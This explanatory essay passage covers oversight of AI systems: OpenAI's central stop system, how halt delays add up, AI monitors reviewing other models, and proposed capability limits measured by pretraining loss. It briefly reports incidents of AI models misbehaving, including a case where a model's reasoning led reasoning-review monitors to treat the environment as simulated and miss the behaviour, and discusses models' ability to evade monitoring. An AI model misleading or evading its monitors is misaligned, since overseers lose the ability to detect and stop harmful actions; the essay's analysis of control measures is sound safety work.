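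Automatic halts are meant for systems that act faster than people can. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop system for the company's research computers, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model checks other models' reasoning and actions, and can raise an alert or pause a job itself. If the stop system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the research models can't continue.

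The 35 seconds are only part of the delay:

actions before the stop = actions per second × (seconds to notice + to decide + to halt)

Suppose an agent performs one action per second and a halt takes 35 seconds to take effect. If a person needs ten minutes to notice a problem and five to decide what to do, the agent completes 935 actions, and an instant halt would have prevented only 35 of them. If a monitoring model detects the problem within five seconds and pauses the job automatically, the agent completes at most 40, so automating detection and the decision to halt prevents far more actions than a faster switch would.

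An alert without an automatic stop can achieve nothing. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that an alert at OpenAI also failed to trigger the expected stop. But automatic stops sometimes interrupt harmless actions. A monitor that wrongly stops one harmless action in 10,000 would cause about 100 interruptions a day in a system that takes a million actions daily. Researchers can tolerate that, but in a gas network or an operating theatre each interruption might be dangerous.

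People can also use AI to supervise AI. After missing the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each selected record, without breaks, would have needed more than 17 years.

The supervising model can make the same mistake as the model it watches. Anthropic found that some newly developed monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors would reliably have caught the behaviour. Monitors that assess a model's actions and ignore its explanations may be harder to mislead. Under Article 14, such monitors can help a human overseer but can't replace one, so someone still has to test them and decide when to trust them.

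### Permission tied to capability

All these safeguards apply once a system exists. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Their reason, quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

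This would answer the complaint that legal duties attach to purposes, because a developer would need permission based on what a model can do, even if nobody had yet decided what to use it for.

OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at that level for the first time in September 2026, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI judges its own product under this rule, since its leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that recommends safeguards.

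A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity on 22 November, to be used together with other measurements. It shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the actual next pieces of text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

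Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's own losses, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that it misses what models learn in the later stage of reinforcement learning, where they practise tasks and receive rewards. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from his article:

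| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that required a pause when a model's loss fell below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o3. Kaplan also argued that a developer could alter a model's loss by changing how it trains or tests the model. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. He prefers a combination of measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

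These are good objections to using loss alone, which Pachocki hadn't proposed, but weaker objections to capability limits in general. A set of tests would be harder to manipulate, though it would give companies more results to argue about.

The proposal also leaves the most important decisions open. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not set the first threshold or the test for showing that people can monitor a model well enough. It is also unclear who would review the evidence and who could order a pause.

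Training compute is easier to measure than capability, but it now looks less useful as a regulatory threshold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. South Korea's compute threshold would not cover those models. A capability test might, but it would not stop a manager from using a CV-screening tool to rank his staff, because such a tool needs only a very small model.
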